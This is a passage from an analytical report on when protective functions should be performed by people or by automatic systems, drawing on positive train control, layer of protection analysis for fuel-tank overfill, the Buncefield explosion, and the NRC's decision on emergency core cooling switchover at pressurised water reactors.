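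The NTSB chose the accidents for this count while it was campaigning for the system. The count also depends on the assumption that the system would have worked each time, but railroads could not have installed the present system in 1969 because it uses satellite positioning. NTSB's *Implement Positive Train Control in 2015* calls what the board first recommended a "forerunner". The number of deaths also doesn't show how much the railroads should have paid to prevent them, or whether the same money would have saved more lives at level crossings.

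The 39-year delay had more than one cause, and it is difficult to separate the demand for proof from the problems of cost and technology. Congress made the system compulsory in 2008. James Hall, a former chairman of the NTSB, said at the same event that it had taken a "tombstone mentality" to get Congress to act, which suggests that Congress was persuaded only after enough people had died. The Associated Press put the property damage from preventable accidents at nearly $385 million over almost half a century, or less than $10 million a year for the whole industry. A railroad that counted only its damaged trains and track had little financial reason to hurry, however good the evidence was.

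Once the law required the system in 2008, nobody could blame the delay on a lack of proof, but the railroads still had to pay for the system and make it work. METRO Magazine gives the original deadline as December 2015, but they did not finish until the end of 2020. Some moved faster, such as Metrolink, a commuter railroad in southern California that expected to equip all its lines before the original deadline. In 2017, nine years after the law passed, an Amtrak train crashed south of Seattle on a new route that had opened without the system, and three people died.

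## How do process plants decide that a protective function is needed?

American railroads learned from decades of accidents what their crews missed. A new chemical plant or fuel depot has no accidents of its own to study, so its engineers work out on paper, usually before start-up, which protective functions it needs. A team goes through the design and lists what could go wrong. For each serious case, the team estimates how often people would be harmed with the planned safeguards in place, and compares that estimate with the highest frequency the owner will accept. If the estimate is higher, the plant needs more protection.

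A common way to make the estimate is layer of protection analysis (LOPA). HSE's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) explains how to apply it to a petrol tank that might overflow. Regulators, companies and trade unions wrote this guidance together after the 2005 explosion at Buncefield, a fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England.

### From a hazard to a gap

Suppose a depot receives petrol by pipeline, and an operator in the control room watches a gauge and stops the flow when the tank is full. The analysts first define the consequence they want to prevent, here a death after the tank overflows and the petrol ignites. Then they list the initiating events, the failures that could start this sequence. These might include a faulty gauge, a miscalculation of the space left in the tank, petrol sent to the wrong tank, or a refinery that keeps pumping after the depot asks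 it to stop.

Analysts estimate how often each initiating event happens. For a human error, they multiply the number of times people do the task each year by the chance of getting it wrong. If operators fill the tank 100 times a year and fail to stop one fill in 1,000, that makes one initiating event every ten years. For an ordinary control system, the guidance sets a minimum rate of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, or about one every 11 years. Owners can't claim a lower rate, even if their records show fewer failures, unless they design and run the whole system to the stricter standard for safety equipment.

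To keep the example simple, suppose the only initiating event is a gauge that sticks during a fill, once every ten years. The tank also has a separate level sensor that sounds an alarm, and the operator fails to stop the flow in response one time in ten. If petrol does overflow, there is a one in ten chance that it ignites with people close enough to be killed. The frequency of fatal accidents is then

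0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 per year.

A real tank has several initiating events, so the analysts repeat the multiplication for each and add the results:

frequency of harm = Σ (frequency of initiating event × chance that conditions let it develop × chance that every safeguard fails × chance that the release does harm).

The second term covers conditions the accident depends on. For example, a tank can overflow only while somebody is filling it. The third multiplies separate probabilities, which is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. HSE therefore counts a safeguard only if it can prevent the harm by itself, is independent of the initiating event and the other safeguards, and can be tested and audited.

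Under the guidance, a scenario that could kill one person is broadly acceptable if it happens less than once in 100,000 years, or 0.00001 times a year. The estimated frequency for this tank is 100 times higher. The depot therefore needs another safeguard with a probability of failure on demand of at most 0.01, or one failure in 100 demands.

The size of the gap depends heavily on how many people the accident could kill. For two to ten deaths, the guidance lowers the broadly acceptable frequency to once in a million years, and for 11 to 50 deaths, to once in ten million years. The same tank with the same operator would then need a safeguard that failed only once in 1,000 or 10,000 demands, respectively. An owner who has already reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable may accept a higher accident frequency than the target, up to once in 10,000 years.

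Engineers group the required performance into safety integrity levels (SILs). The levels come from IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, and from IEC 61511, its version for the process industries. A SIL 1 function fails on between one in ten and one in 100 demands. Each higher level is ten times stricter, up to SIL 4. The tank's new function may fail on at most one in 100 demands, which is the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. An owner who orders a "SIL 1" system could get one that fails on one in 20 demands, so he should specify the one-in-100 limit or ask for SIL 2.

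Staff also have to keep testing the function, because a level switch may do nothing for years and nobody notices when it breaks. If it breaks unnoticed at a constant rate λ and staff test it every T years, each failure goes undetected for half an interval on average, so the switch is out of action about λT/2 of the time. A switch that breaks once in 50 years and is tested every year has a probability of failure on demand of 0.01. Testing it only every four years raises that probability to 0.04, and the risk again exceeds the tolerable level.

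The owner can know all this before the first delivery. As with the reactor, a human trial would take far longer, because the owner should expect only one overflow in 100 years that the operator fails to stop.

### How much credit an operator gets

The operator's one-in-ten failure rate is as much a convention as a measurement. Under IEC 61511, if an alarm reaches the operator through the ordinary control system, analysts may credit the alarm and her response with reducing the risk by at most a factor of ten. To get this credit, the alarm can't use a part whose failure started the trouble, which rules out an alarm driven by the stuck gauge. The operator must also have time to stop the flow safely. According to Purdue University's teaching slides, the alarm should alert her instead of being a reading she has to notice, and somebody should always be on duty where it can be heard. The slides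 also list training, written procedures, and about 20 minutes to respond.

The credit covers the whole chain from sensor to valve. If the sensor and the valve each fail one time in 50 and the operator misses one alarm in ten, the chain fails about 14 per cent of the time, which is too often to earn the full credit. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool for checking such cases. It estimates how long the operator needs to decide and act, and how likely the rest of the chain is to fail.

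Purdue's slides also warn against crediting the operator more than once. If she caused the initiating event by forgetting the fill while she dealt with something else, she may still be distracted when the alarm sounds. Missing the alarm half of the time instead of one time in ten would make fatal accidents five times as frequent as calculated.

These rules affect whether people should perform a protective function before it is automated. If the gap is a factor of ten or less and nobody has yet counted the operator, an owner might reasonably assign the function to her. But the tank's gap is still 100 after counting her. Asking her to fill it would mean counting her twice and assuming she is ten times as reliable as the standard allows. HSE says an operator is unlikely to be acceptable as part of an overfill prevention system rated above SIL 1.

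Some practitioners think plants undervalue human response. Process Improvement Institute (2026), a consultancy, calls it a potentially great safeguard because a person can recognise a false alarm and avoid an unnecessary shutdown, and notes that instruments fail too. Avoiding unnecessary shutdowns is an advantage, but it doesn't raise the operator's success rate when the danger is real.

Others doubt that plants can justify even the credit they claim. Logerot (2022), in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, asks whether plants do enough to ensure that operators respond successfully to alarms 90 per cent of the time. A formal analysis of the operator's task can provide the initial estimate, but it is harder to establish whether she still performs that well years later, as HSE (2016) acknowledges. Staff can test a switch every year, but testing a person in a comparable way requires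 drills or planted faults, which have the problems already described for airport screeners.

### Which alarms to keep

The credit assumes that the operator notices this alarm among all the others. A software alarm costs almost nothing to add, and each one looks prudent by itself, so plants tend to accumulate them. Two widely used documents call for plants to review their alarms one by one, a process engineers call alarm rationalisation. They are the American standard ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users. For each alarm, a team asks what it warns of, what the operator should do, what would happen if she did nothing, and how long she has. The alarm stays only if she must act and has time to.

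Rationalisation tests whether existing human oversight is necessary. If an alarm requires no action, the plant can delete it or keep it as a log entry. If it requires action but leaves no time to act, deleting it would leave the hazard in place, so the plant needs an earlier alarm, an automatic function or a change to the process.

The team can't settle these questions just by counting how often each alarm has sounded, because an alarm that has never sounded may be the only warning of a runaway reaction. The alarm log is more useful for finding alarms that sound every day and that operators silence without acting. A shorter alarm list after the review gives operators less to deal with, but somebody still has to check whether they respond better to the remaining alarms.

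Some experimental evidence suggests that cluttered alarms slow people down. In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), 92 people, mostly engineering students, dealt with equipment failures in a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 possible alarms. The group that saw the alarms in no order of importance responded more slowly than the other groups, opened more screens than needed, and sometimes followed the procedure for the wrong alarm.

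In the hardest scenario, a supervisor told participants to concentrate only on the reactor alarm, and none of them did. This suggests that telling people to ignore an alarm is less effective than removing it. But the experiment compared ranked alarms with unranked ones, not a long list with a short one, and the participants had only an hour's training. Experienced operators might cope better with a crowded screen.

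### Buncefield

At Buncefield, the human watchers, the alarms and an automatic safeguard all failed on the same night. *Buncefield*, by the COMAH Competent Authority, the regulators jointly responsible for Britain's major-hazard sites, reconstructs what happened. Petrol began to flow into Tank 912 on the evening of Saturday 10 December 2005. At 3:05 the next morning the gauge stuck while the tank kept filling. The tank had alarms at three levels, but all three depended on the gauge, so none sounded. The supervisors usually waited for an alarm before acting, and they didn't notice.

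A separate switch near the top of the tank should have sounded a final alarm and closed the pipeline valves automatically. The switch had a test lever that only a padlock could hold in its working position. The manufacturer had not explained this to the contractor that installed the switch. The contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was for preventing tampering and left it off.

By 5:37 petrol was spilling from the roof. A cloud of vapour spread until it was about 360 metres across. Tanker drivers and people outside the depot saw it and warned the staff, who pressed the fire alarm at 6:01. The cloud exploded almost immediately, probably ignited by a spark from the firewater pump as it started. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire lasted five days. Nobody died, but the explosion happened early on a Sunday, when the industrial estate next door was quiet.

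On paper, Tank 912 at Buncefield had three alarms and a switch to protect it, but LOPA would have given no credit for the alarms once the gauge had failed. The switch didn't work without its padlock, so if the gauge stuck, the tank would overflow unless somebody happened to notice. The formula λT/2 wouldn't have revealed this, because it assumes that each test leaves the device working, whereas testing at Buncefield left the switch disabled.

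The supervisors worked in conditions that made monitoring difficult. They could see only one tank's full display at a time, and they worked 12-hour shifts, with overtime sometimes bringing their week to 84 hours. They could not directly read the flow in two of the three pipelines. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the pipeline feeding Tank 912 rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. If the space left at the top of a tank gives an operator 20 minutes to respond at the lower rate, it gives only about 12 at the higher one, so even an operator who met the conditions for credit in the evening might not have met them by morning.

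The alarms also lacked the clear purpose that rationalisation requires. Each of the eight supervisors used them differently, and when space was short they sometimes let the level rise past the "high" alarm, or even the "high-high" alarm above it. The written procedures did not specify when this was acceptable. An alarm is a poor emergency warning if people usually carry on for a while after it sounds.

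But the people on watch had learned that the gauge kept sticking. It had stuck 14 times in just over three months. Supervisors sometimes fixed it by raising the gauge to the top and letting it settle, and they didn't always record the fault. They had brought in a small alarm clock, partly to remind them when a tank was nearly full. One had asked for a back-up switch because the gauging system was becoming unreliable. The operations manager did not know how often the gauge had failed. Their watchkeeping had produced evidence that the depot needed better protection, but the managers did not use it.

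### What the regulators required

In 2007 the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board, the independent body that supervised the investigation, called for automatic overfill protection at all depots of this type. In its *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites*, the board said the system should be physically and electrically separate from the gauge, and should stop the flow without human action if people have not responded to a warning. An earlier joint task group of regulators and industry had not required automatic systems.

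The Board's main argument was that the safeguards should be independent. If people both control the filling and respond to the final alarm, one event that distracts or disables them can defeat both safeguards. Machines fail in different ways from people, so a person and a machine are less likely to fail at the same time than two safeguards that both rely on people. The Board also thought engineers could test and audit an automatic system with more confidence than a manual one.

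This argument requires the accident to be severe enough to justify the cost, regardless of how often tanks overflow. The Board made no detailed cost-benefit assessment where it considered the need for action self-evident, and judged the benefits of preventing another Buncefield "beyond argument". That may be right for a large depot beside an industrial estate, but it is less obvious for a remote one.

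The 2009 guidance requires at least SIL 1 for large petrol tanks, and each site must use LOPA or a similar method to determine whether it needs more. The system should preferably be automatic, but if automatic protection on an existing tank would create more serious risks elsewhere, the owner may propose an alternative and must show that it reduces the risk as effectively. If the alternative relies on operators, the owner must also show that they will be available and reliable, and must keep monitoring their performance.

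So the regulators decided that a whole class of tanks needed the function, without first asking each depot to try a human watch, and used analysis mainly to decide how good the function had to be. They did have to accept human watches temporarily at some existing depots, where automatic protection raised unsolved problems with pressure surges. Under a regulators' policy available from UKOPA (2025), an association of pipeline operators, these sites would have three years to upgrade once solutions existed. Until then, inspectors would check that the sites kept their existing protection in working order. This interim human oversight is defensible because it is meant to reduce the danger during a delay, not to prove that the function is needed.

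### Where the calculation goes wrong

LOPA multiplies several estimates, so their errors multiply too. If each of the three estimates in the tank example is a third of its true value, the true frequency of fatal accidents is 27 times the calculated one. HSE warns that manufacturers often measure failure rates in ideal conditions, and that analysts copy published values without their caveats.

For equipment that fails often, a plant can quickly correct the estimate from its records. Fourteen sticking gauges in just over three months is a rate of about 50 a year, 500 times the figure in the example. Most of those failures were not demands, because a stuck gauge matters only if the tank is filling and nobody notices in time. But the rate was so far above the estimate that somebody should have redone the analysis. Under the guidance, owners should record every demand on the protection system,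 how the system performed, every spurious trip, and every fault found in testing. They can do this with the automatic function already installed.

Operating experience also shows when an old analysis no longer fits the plant. Buncefield's throughput had grown fourfold since the late 1960s, and much of the increase came after a neighbouring terminal closed in 2002. More deliveries mean more chances for an error, and busier supervisors are more likely to miss one. Under the guidance, people who do the work should join the analysis, because they may fill a tank differently from how the designers or managers intended.

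Independence is harder to check from experience, because safeguards seldom fail together before an accident. Analysts have to look for what the safeguards share, which may not appear on the wiring diagram. Physically and electrically separate systems can still depend on the competence of one firm's staff. At Buncefield, the same contractor supplied and installed the independent switch and maintained the gauge. It did not investigate why the gauge kept sticking, and it did not understand what the padlock was for.

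The calculation can't include a hazard that nobody listed. HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* found incomplete lists of initiating events in real overfill studies, so the studies may have underestimated how often the safeguards would have to act. A team can reduce such omissions by being more thorough.

Ignorance about the consequence is worse. According to the 2009 guidance, analysts before Buncefield might well have assumed that an overflowing petrol tank would cause a fire that killed at most one person. They did not know that petrol cascading down the side of a tank could feed such a large vapour cloud, and in 2007 models still could not predict the blast damage. Raising the expected deaths from one to between 11 and 50 lowers the acceptable frequency by a factor of 100. If nothing else in the calculation changed, a tank that had seemed to need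 no further protection could need a SIL 2 function.

A human trial at a single depot could not practicably have corrected that assumption, because the depot would have had to overflow in calm weather to show what could happen. The evidence has to come from research and from accidents at other sites. UKOPA (2025) describes an American accident in which operators failed to check a tank as their procedures required and arrived to find it overflowing. The wind carried petrol vapour about 1,000 feet to an incinerator, and the explosion killed one man and injured 23 people. The document also cites a review of 242 storage tank accidents, 29 of which involved operator error, including 15 overfills. A depot owner who had never had an overflow could use such cases to check his list of hazards. The Board recommended that the fuel storage industry set up a system for collecting and sharing data on overfills,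 equipment failures and alarm defects, so that owners could learn from incidents at other depots before having one themselves.

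## How did nuclear regulators choose between operators and automatic systems?

Engineers at a fuel depot calculate whether a tank needs another safeguard, but designers of a nuclear power plant sometimes know from the physics that a protective function is needed and argue about whether an operator or an automatic system should perform it. In the early 1980s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sponsored a general method for settling such arguments. In 1995, it decided a case about how reactors switch from one source of emergency cooling water to another after a pipe breaks.

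### A method for dividing the work

*A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions* (Pulliam, Price and colleagues, 1983) is the source of the general method. It uses "control function" for anything the control room does to the plant, including protective actions, so the method also covers what this report calls oversight.

Most of them worked for BioTechnology, a company that had earlier studied weapons and other systems for the US Department of Defense. The department's regulations required designers to allocate functions between people and machines as a separate step. Price and Pulliam report in *The Allocation of Functions in Man-Machine Systems* that they "could not find a single case" in which designers had done this systematically for a whole system. They blamed the lack of a recognised method. The company recommended developing one and later did so for the NRC,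 which gave it an interest in finding that none existed. Designers may also have considered the allocation without recording it. But a NASA workshop in 1982 found much the same for aircraft and spacecraft pilots.

Older industries managed without a method because they could tolerate mistakes. Pulliam and colleagues give the example of the car, whose controls improved over about 30 years as several hundred manufacturers put thousands of models on the road. The designers drove cars themselves and could get a new model from concept to road test in 6 to 18 months. By contrast, a nuclear plant takes years to build and differs from the last one, and its designers will never operate it. The owner can't wait for several generations of plants to show which jobs people do badly.

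The method starts after engineers have divided the plant into functions and proposed equipment for each. A small team of engineers and human factors specialists, chaired by someone from neither group, then considers one function at a time.

The team first asks whether a machine must perform the function. A machine must do so if the conditions would harm a person, if the work demands speed or analysis beyond human ability, if the law requires automation, or if the plant's safety policy calls for the function to start without the operators. If no workable machine exists, the team has to divide the function differently or ask the engineers for another design, rather than just give the job to people.

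The team then asks whether a person must perform the function. People decide whether to run the plant and what it should produce. They also keep any function that a law or labour agreement reserves for them, or that no machine can perform. If neither people nor machines can do the work, the function goes back for redesign. Some of these reasons for using a person, such as a labour agreement, are not evidence that people are safer.

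The two questions leave most functions unassigned. For these, the team breaks the work into activities such as sensing, interpreting, deciding and responding, and estimates how well a person and a machine would do each. If one is clearly better at the whole function, the team assigns the function to that one. Otherwise, the team can split it between them. The team also gives people some tasks that a machine could do equally well, since the crew is already there and paid for. Operators who do some of the work also have a better idea of what the plant is doing, and the team can even take tasks back from the machine for this reason. The team assigns any remaining tasks by cost or preference.

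Operators still have a role in an automated function because they may need to intervene in an emergency. A function assigned to an operator gets some automatic support, and the team has to consider what happens if the operator does nothing.

The team then tests the result. It asks whether people can do the work assigned to them, and whether operators will know enough about the state of the plant and find the job acceptable. It also asks whether the costs are acceptable and whether the planned training, procedures and staffing are adequate. Pulliam and colleagues tell the team to be permissive when it first allocates functions and conservative when it tests them. The team reworks anything that fails.

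No step requires people to perform a function before a machine does. The team can use results from a mock-up or prototype, but these rarely exist early in a design, so the team relies on expert judgement and experience with similar plants. It also takes each function from the engineering design as given, although analysts check near the end that the full set of functions is necessary and complete. Two teams could follow every step and still disagree about the allocation. Pulliam and colleagues called allocation "an intractable problem" and promised only that designers would consider it in an orderly way.

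Nine years later, experts from eight countries were still complaining that designers did not always divide functions systematically between operators and automatic systems. *The role of automation and humans in nuclear power plants* (1992), their report for the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, bases this on reports of significant events and reviews of past and current designs. Europeans had studied design, training and management after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, but had paid little formal attention to the role given to operators.

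The experts concluded that no procedure could produce a single correct allocation of tasks. They recommended automating rigid, tedious or stressful tasks and leaving operators to manage the unexpected. They also wanted automatic systems to be reliable enough that operators would not have to take over suddenly after a failure. These principles clearly favor automating a fixed list of valve movements during an accident, but at many American reactors operators carried out the list themselves.

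### Two sources of water

In a pressurised water reactor, water under high pressure carries heat away from the core. If a pipe breaks, the water escapes, and emergency pumps replace it from a large storage tank. The lost water collects in a sump at the bottom of the containment building. Before the tank runs out, the crew or an automatic system must switch the pumps to the sump to reuse the water. Switching too late can leave the pumps with no water, and switching too early is also dangerous because the sump may not yet hold enough.

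Nobody needed a trial to show that this function was necessary, because the tank holds a limited amount of water and the core still needs cooling after the water runs out. Of the three claims in the first section, only the two about how well people and machines perform were in dispute.

The main study of that dispute is *Estimated Net Value and Uncertainty for Automating ECCS Switchover at PWRs*, by Brideau, Comes and colleagues, which the NRC published in February 1996. (ECCS is the emergency core cooling system, and a PWR is a pressurised water reactor.) Operators at the older plants moved all the valves themselves, while newer plants had at least some automation. A semi-automatic system moves the valves for the low-pressure pumps and leaves the rest to operators. A fully automatic system also handles the high-pressure pumps.

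The NRC's review criteria preferred an automatic system but accepted a manual one on two conditions. The instruments had to let the operator make the right decision at the right time, and the operator had to have enough time and information to correct an error before it did serious harm. Brideau and colleagues mention no fixed number of minutes in these conditions, so whether a manual system was acceptable depended on each plant's tank, pumps and procedures. NRC's *Issue 27* records that reviewers also asked which other safety actions had to be automatic, and that the agency moved this question into its work on criteria for operator actions.

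At the plant that Brideau and colleagues used as their main example, operators aimed to finish the switch within 13 minutes and took about nine on average in simulator exercises. Operators at Haddam Neck, in Connecticut, had less time because the plant's pumps were large and its tank held 100,000 gallons, about a third as much as those at later plants. The switch there also required many separate actions. A study submitted by the plant's owner attributed about 16 per cent of its total risk of core damage to operators failing to complete the switch.

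A written procedure can also allow operators more time than they have. One plant's procedure required operators to stop all the injection pumps during the switch and allowed up to ten minutes before restarting them. Later analysis, based partly on large-scale tests, indicated that stopping injection for about two minutes after a large break might uncover the core. A crew could have followed the procedure and still damaged the reactor. The owner rewrote it. Years of normal operation would not have revealed the error, because nobody makes the switch until there is an accident.

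NRC's *Issue 24* traces the dispute to a review of cases in which automatic systems falsely activated emergency cooling, especially four at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio during 1980. This report calls such activations false interventions. By the 1990s the question had become whether plants with manual switching should have to automate it.

### How often the operators would fail

Studies of individual plants gave very different estimates of the chance that operators would fail to make the switch after a large pipe break. The estimate was 0.12 at Turkey Point, 0.001 at Oconee, and lower still at Kewaunee. Some of that difference may be real, because plants have different tanks and controls. But an earlier study of Oconee had used much higher values than the later one, so the analysts' assumptions also had a large effect on the estimates.

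Brideau and colleagues therefore went through the emergency procedure line by line. They watched a crew in the simulator and took account of where each control was on the panel. In this control room, a supervisor reads out each instruction. An operator repeats it and carries it out, while a senior operator watches. For each step, the calculation is

chance of failure = chance that the supervisor skips the line + (chance that the operator uses the wrong control × chance that nobody notices).

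Restarting two of the pumps is one such step. The supervisor skips the line with probability 0.002. The operator picks the wrong control with probability 0.001, and both colleagues miss the mistake with probability 0.15. The total probability of failure is 0.002 + 0.001 × 0.15 = 0.00215, or about one in 465 attempts.

Almost all of that comes from the skipped line. The plant had two separate sets of pumps and valves, called trains, so that one could fail without stopping the cooling. But a single line in the procedure covered the pumps in both. If the supervisor skipped it, neither pump would restart.

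Before starting the switch, the crew had to recognise the accident and respond to the alarm for low water in the tank. The chance that everyone would miss this alarm was about 1.5 in a million if no other alarm was sounding, but 1.2 in a thousand, or 800 times as high, if five others already were. Brideau and colleagues assumed five others were sounding and added the chance that the crew would fail to diagnose the accident, which was 5 in a thousand for a large break with 14 minutes available. By this estimate, the crew would fail to begin the switch in about one in 160 large breaks and, with 30 minutes for diagnosis, about one in 700 very small breaks.

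These probabilities are estimates rather than rates measured from real failures. Most come from a handbook of human error rates, adjusted for stress and control-room conditions, and the estimate for diagnosis draws on data from 63 trials of a similar task. Brideau and colleagues sometimes used the low end of the handbook's range because the procedure was well written and the crew followed it with discipline. They acknowledge that the analysis depends on crews continuing to do so. The failure rate could be much higher at a plant where crews are less disciplined.

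### What each option was worth

Brideau and colleagues estimated the effect on safety by combining these errors with the frequency of pipe breaks and other failures. The table gives their average estimates of how often a failed switch would damage the core. It also gives the chance that each change would be worth its cost, depending on whether the NRC renewed the plants' licences. Renewal would extend a plant's average remaining life from 19 years to 39. Some of the frequencies come from subtracting one of their figures from another.

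| System | Core damage from a failed switch, per reactor | Chance the change is worth its cost, without renewal | With renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Once in 22,000 years | – | – |
| Semi-automatic, started by operators | Once in 33,000 years | 20% | 40% |
| Semi-automatic, starts by itself | Once in about 70,000 years | 45% | 80% |
| Fully automatic | Once in about 330,000 years | 50% | Over 95% |
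| Manual, one train at a time | Once in about 48,000 years | Over 95% | Over 95% |

The most detailed comparison was between the manual system and the semi-automatic one that operators start. Converting a reactor from the manual to the semi-automatic system would prevent about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ core damage accidents a year on average. Across 36 reactors over 19 years, that is about a 1 in 86 chance of preventing one accident. There was also about a 22 per cent chance that conversion would make core damage more likely, because the new equipment and procedure could fail in new ways.

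Brideau and colleagues estimated that converting all these reactors would cost about $12 million, plus $5 million for testing and maintenance. The plants' owners would save an average of about $7 million on clean-up and replacement electricity. The benefit to the public was only about $0.9 million, mainly because the containment building would probably hold. On average, costs exceeded benefits by about $9 million without licence renewal and $4 million with it.

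The benefit to the public depends on the dollar value the analysts assigned to radiation exposure. They used $1,000 per person-rem, a unit of the total dose to a population, and had this figure also cover property damage outside the plant. One could reasonably think that value too low, but even with renewal, it would have had to be about five times higher for the public benefit to make the average result break even.

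This semi-automatic system helped so little because it mostly automated the intervention itself. Operators still had to recognise the accident, notice the alarm, check the water levels and arm the valves. Their failure to enter the right procedure was the largest source of risk in both systems, and semi-automation did not address it. It mainly spared operators from stopping and restarting pumps, and shortened the procedure from 30 steps to 26. A system that started by itself would also have taken over the decision to switch, so its estimated benefit is much larger.

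The most cost-effective change was to keep the switching manual but have the crew switch one train at a time, so that a skipped line in the procedure would disable only that train. Brideau and colleagues estimated that this would prevent 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ core damage accidents per reactor each year, more than the semi-automatic system would. Rewriting the procedure and training material would cost about $7,500 per plant, while converting a plant would cost more than $300,000.

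That estimate is probably generous. It assumes that the new procedure removes all the risk from errors that disable both trains, but a supervisor distracted enough to skip a line for one train might skip it for the other. Working on one train at a time could also take longer. Still, the change required so little that it would have been worth making even if it removed only a small part of the risk. Crews could have tried it in a simulator first.

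The estimates for full automation are also optimistic. Brideau and colleagues doubled the estimated cost of the plant modifications, but the owner of the Salem plant had found that some such changes could let one broken component disable the emergency cooling. Avoiding that might have required a complete redesign. Brideau and colleagues also assumed that the only remaining failures would be logic faults and miscalibrated level sensors, which leaves out the false switching that had started the dispute.

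An earlier NRC screening did include false activations, using reports from 1987 to 1990. It concentrated on operators failing to open the sump valves, and estimated the frequency of core damage from manual switching at 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ a year, from semi-automatic switching at 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and from fully automatic switching at 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. The manual figure was about 15 times lower than the later estimate by Brideau and colleagues. Full automation looked only slightly better than the semi-automatic system, whereas in the later study it looked about ten times better. The two analyses counted different failures, so their figures can't go in one table, but the disagreement means the case for full automation was weaker than the last columns of the table suggest.

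Brideau and colleagues reported wide uncertainty in their estimate for manual switching, with a 90 per cent range of 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ core damage accidents a year, a factor of nearly 40. They also combined the controls of one plant with an accident model from a second and radiation estimates from a third, because building a full model of a single plant was beyond the study's scope.

### No new requirements

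The NRC's staff proposed to leave the plants as they were. The agency's independent safety committee agreed in a short letter from its chairman, *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue 24* (Kress, 1995), which gave no reasons. The NRC closed the issue at the end of October 1995 with no new requirements. It said that the reduction in risk was too small to justify the cost, and that 20 more years of operation would not have changed this conclusion.

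The decision is reasonable for the semi-automatic system. It doesn't show that operators were better at the job, since every automatic option had a lower estimated risk than the existing manual one. The NRC also did not require the new procedure, even though its contractors had found it very likely to be worth the cost. Some owners had already changed their procedures after earlier reviews, but that is a weak reason not to require the others to do so.

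The choice depended partly on who had the burden of proof. For an existing plant, the NRC had to show that a change would add substantial protection, and its draft guidelines suggested that the change should reduce the expected number of core damage accidents by at least 10⁻⁵ a year before anyone studied the costs. But its criteria for reviewing designs started from a preference for automatic switching. There is a good argument for treating older plants more leniently, because adding equipment later costs more, exposes the installers to radiation and can introduce faults. But it means that older plants continued to rely on operators largely because that was the existing arrangement.

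Waiting for more experience with manual switching would not have settled the matter. At the estimated rate, 36 reactors would have one core damage accident from failed switching about every 600 years. Even if they all ran for another 19 years without one, the true rate could still be about 95 times the estimate, by the rule of three.

The plants' experience also showed that an automatic system can switch when there is no accident, as happened four times in one year at Davis-Besse. By studying real procedures, control panels and crews at the manual plants, analysts discovered that one skipped line in a procedure could disable both trains. At one site, the owner had converted only one of the two reactors, so Brideau and colleagues could compare the two control rooms directly.

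## How is the function handed over, and can people take it back?

An owner who decides to automate the watch can hand over the job in stages. The device can first run silently, then advise the operator, then act while she can still object, and finally act alone, with somebody checking its record later. Each stage gives the device more authority and the owner a different kind of evidence. The table applies these stages to the reactor.

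| Stage | What the owner can learn | When to move on | When to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | What share of cooling failures people catch, how fast, and how often they act needlessly | The reactor needs watching, and a machine might do it better or more cheaply | There is no earlier stage, but if people respond too late, the owner should install a machine at once |
| Parallel running | Which failures each side catches, and how often the machine would have acted needlessly | The machine misses little that people catch, and engineers can explain what it misses | The machine misses a dangerous failure and nobody knows why |
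| Machine advice | Whether people understand the advice, and when they reject it | Reviewers find that the advice people rejected was usually right | People follow bad advice in a test, or ignore good advice because of false alarms |
| Machine acts unless a person objects | What the machine's actions do to the real process, and whether people's objections are right | Objections mostly block correct actions | An objection prevents harm, or people fail to object in a test |
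| Machine acts, people audit later | How often the machine acts wrongly over the long run | This is the last stage | Auditors find a missed failure, or somebody changes the process, the sensors or the software |

Until the fourth stage, the device can't act by itself. A parallel run can show the owner that it would have dumped a batch at 2:40, but not whether dumping the batch would have worked. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, which covers AI systems that help run online services. They argue that a silent trial in a live service can show that people use a system, but that only a comparison planned in advance, which measures both recovery and harmful side effects, can show that outcomes improved. Of the 22 systems they audited, 14 only advised people and six could investigate but not change anything. The remaining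 two could make changes, and neither had been through such a comparison.

In the fourth stage, a lack of objections is ambiguous. If the operator hasn't objected for six months, the device may have made no mistakes, or she may have stopped looking, like the Uber operator in Tempe. The owner can test her attention in a simulator by having the device announce a plainly wrong action and seeing whether she stops it.

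Auditors can easily review each case in which the device acted. But if the device missed a cooling failure and the relief valve released the pressure, the miss may go unnoticed. So the auditors also need to check a sample of the batches in which the device did nothing.

### A parallel run with numbers

Cooling failures are too rare for a useful parallel run at one reactor. Suppose the owner has 40 reactors and runs the device silently at all of them. At the earlier rate of one failure every two years per reactor, they would have about 20 a year. In a year, his operators catch 16 and the device catches 15. Twelve are on both lists, so together they catch 16 + 15 − 12 = 19.

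The owner also wants to know how many failures both missed. He can estimate this with capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch has marks. Here the device's 15 failures are the second catch. The operators caught 12 of those, or 80 per cent. If they also caught 80 per cent of all the failures, their 16 catches imply a total of

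16 × 15 / 12 = 20.

This estimate implies one failure that neither the operators nor the device caught. The estimate is rough even if operators are just as likely to catch a failure the device misses as one it catches. If there had been 25 failures, the two lists would still share 12 or more about one time in 20. The owner therefore can't confidently rule out as many as six failures that both missed.

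The device caught almost as many failures as the operators did, but four failures were caught only by the operators. Removing the operators would therefore reduce the number caught from 19 to 15. If other safeguards stop nine in ten of the missed failures, as assumed earlier, the 40 plants would have an explosion about once in ten years with both the operators and the device watching, and once in two years with the device alone. At $20 million per explosion, the four catches are worth about $8 million a year, while the human watches cost $40 million, so an owner who counted only money would still remove the operators.

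Before deciding, he should find out what the operators noticed in those four cases. If they heard a pump straining, for example, a vibration sensor might let the device catch the same failures. The seven failures that only one side caught are more useful for improving the device than the estimated total.

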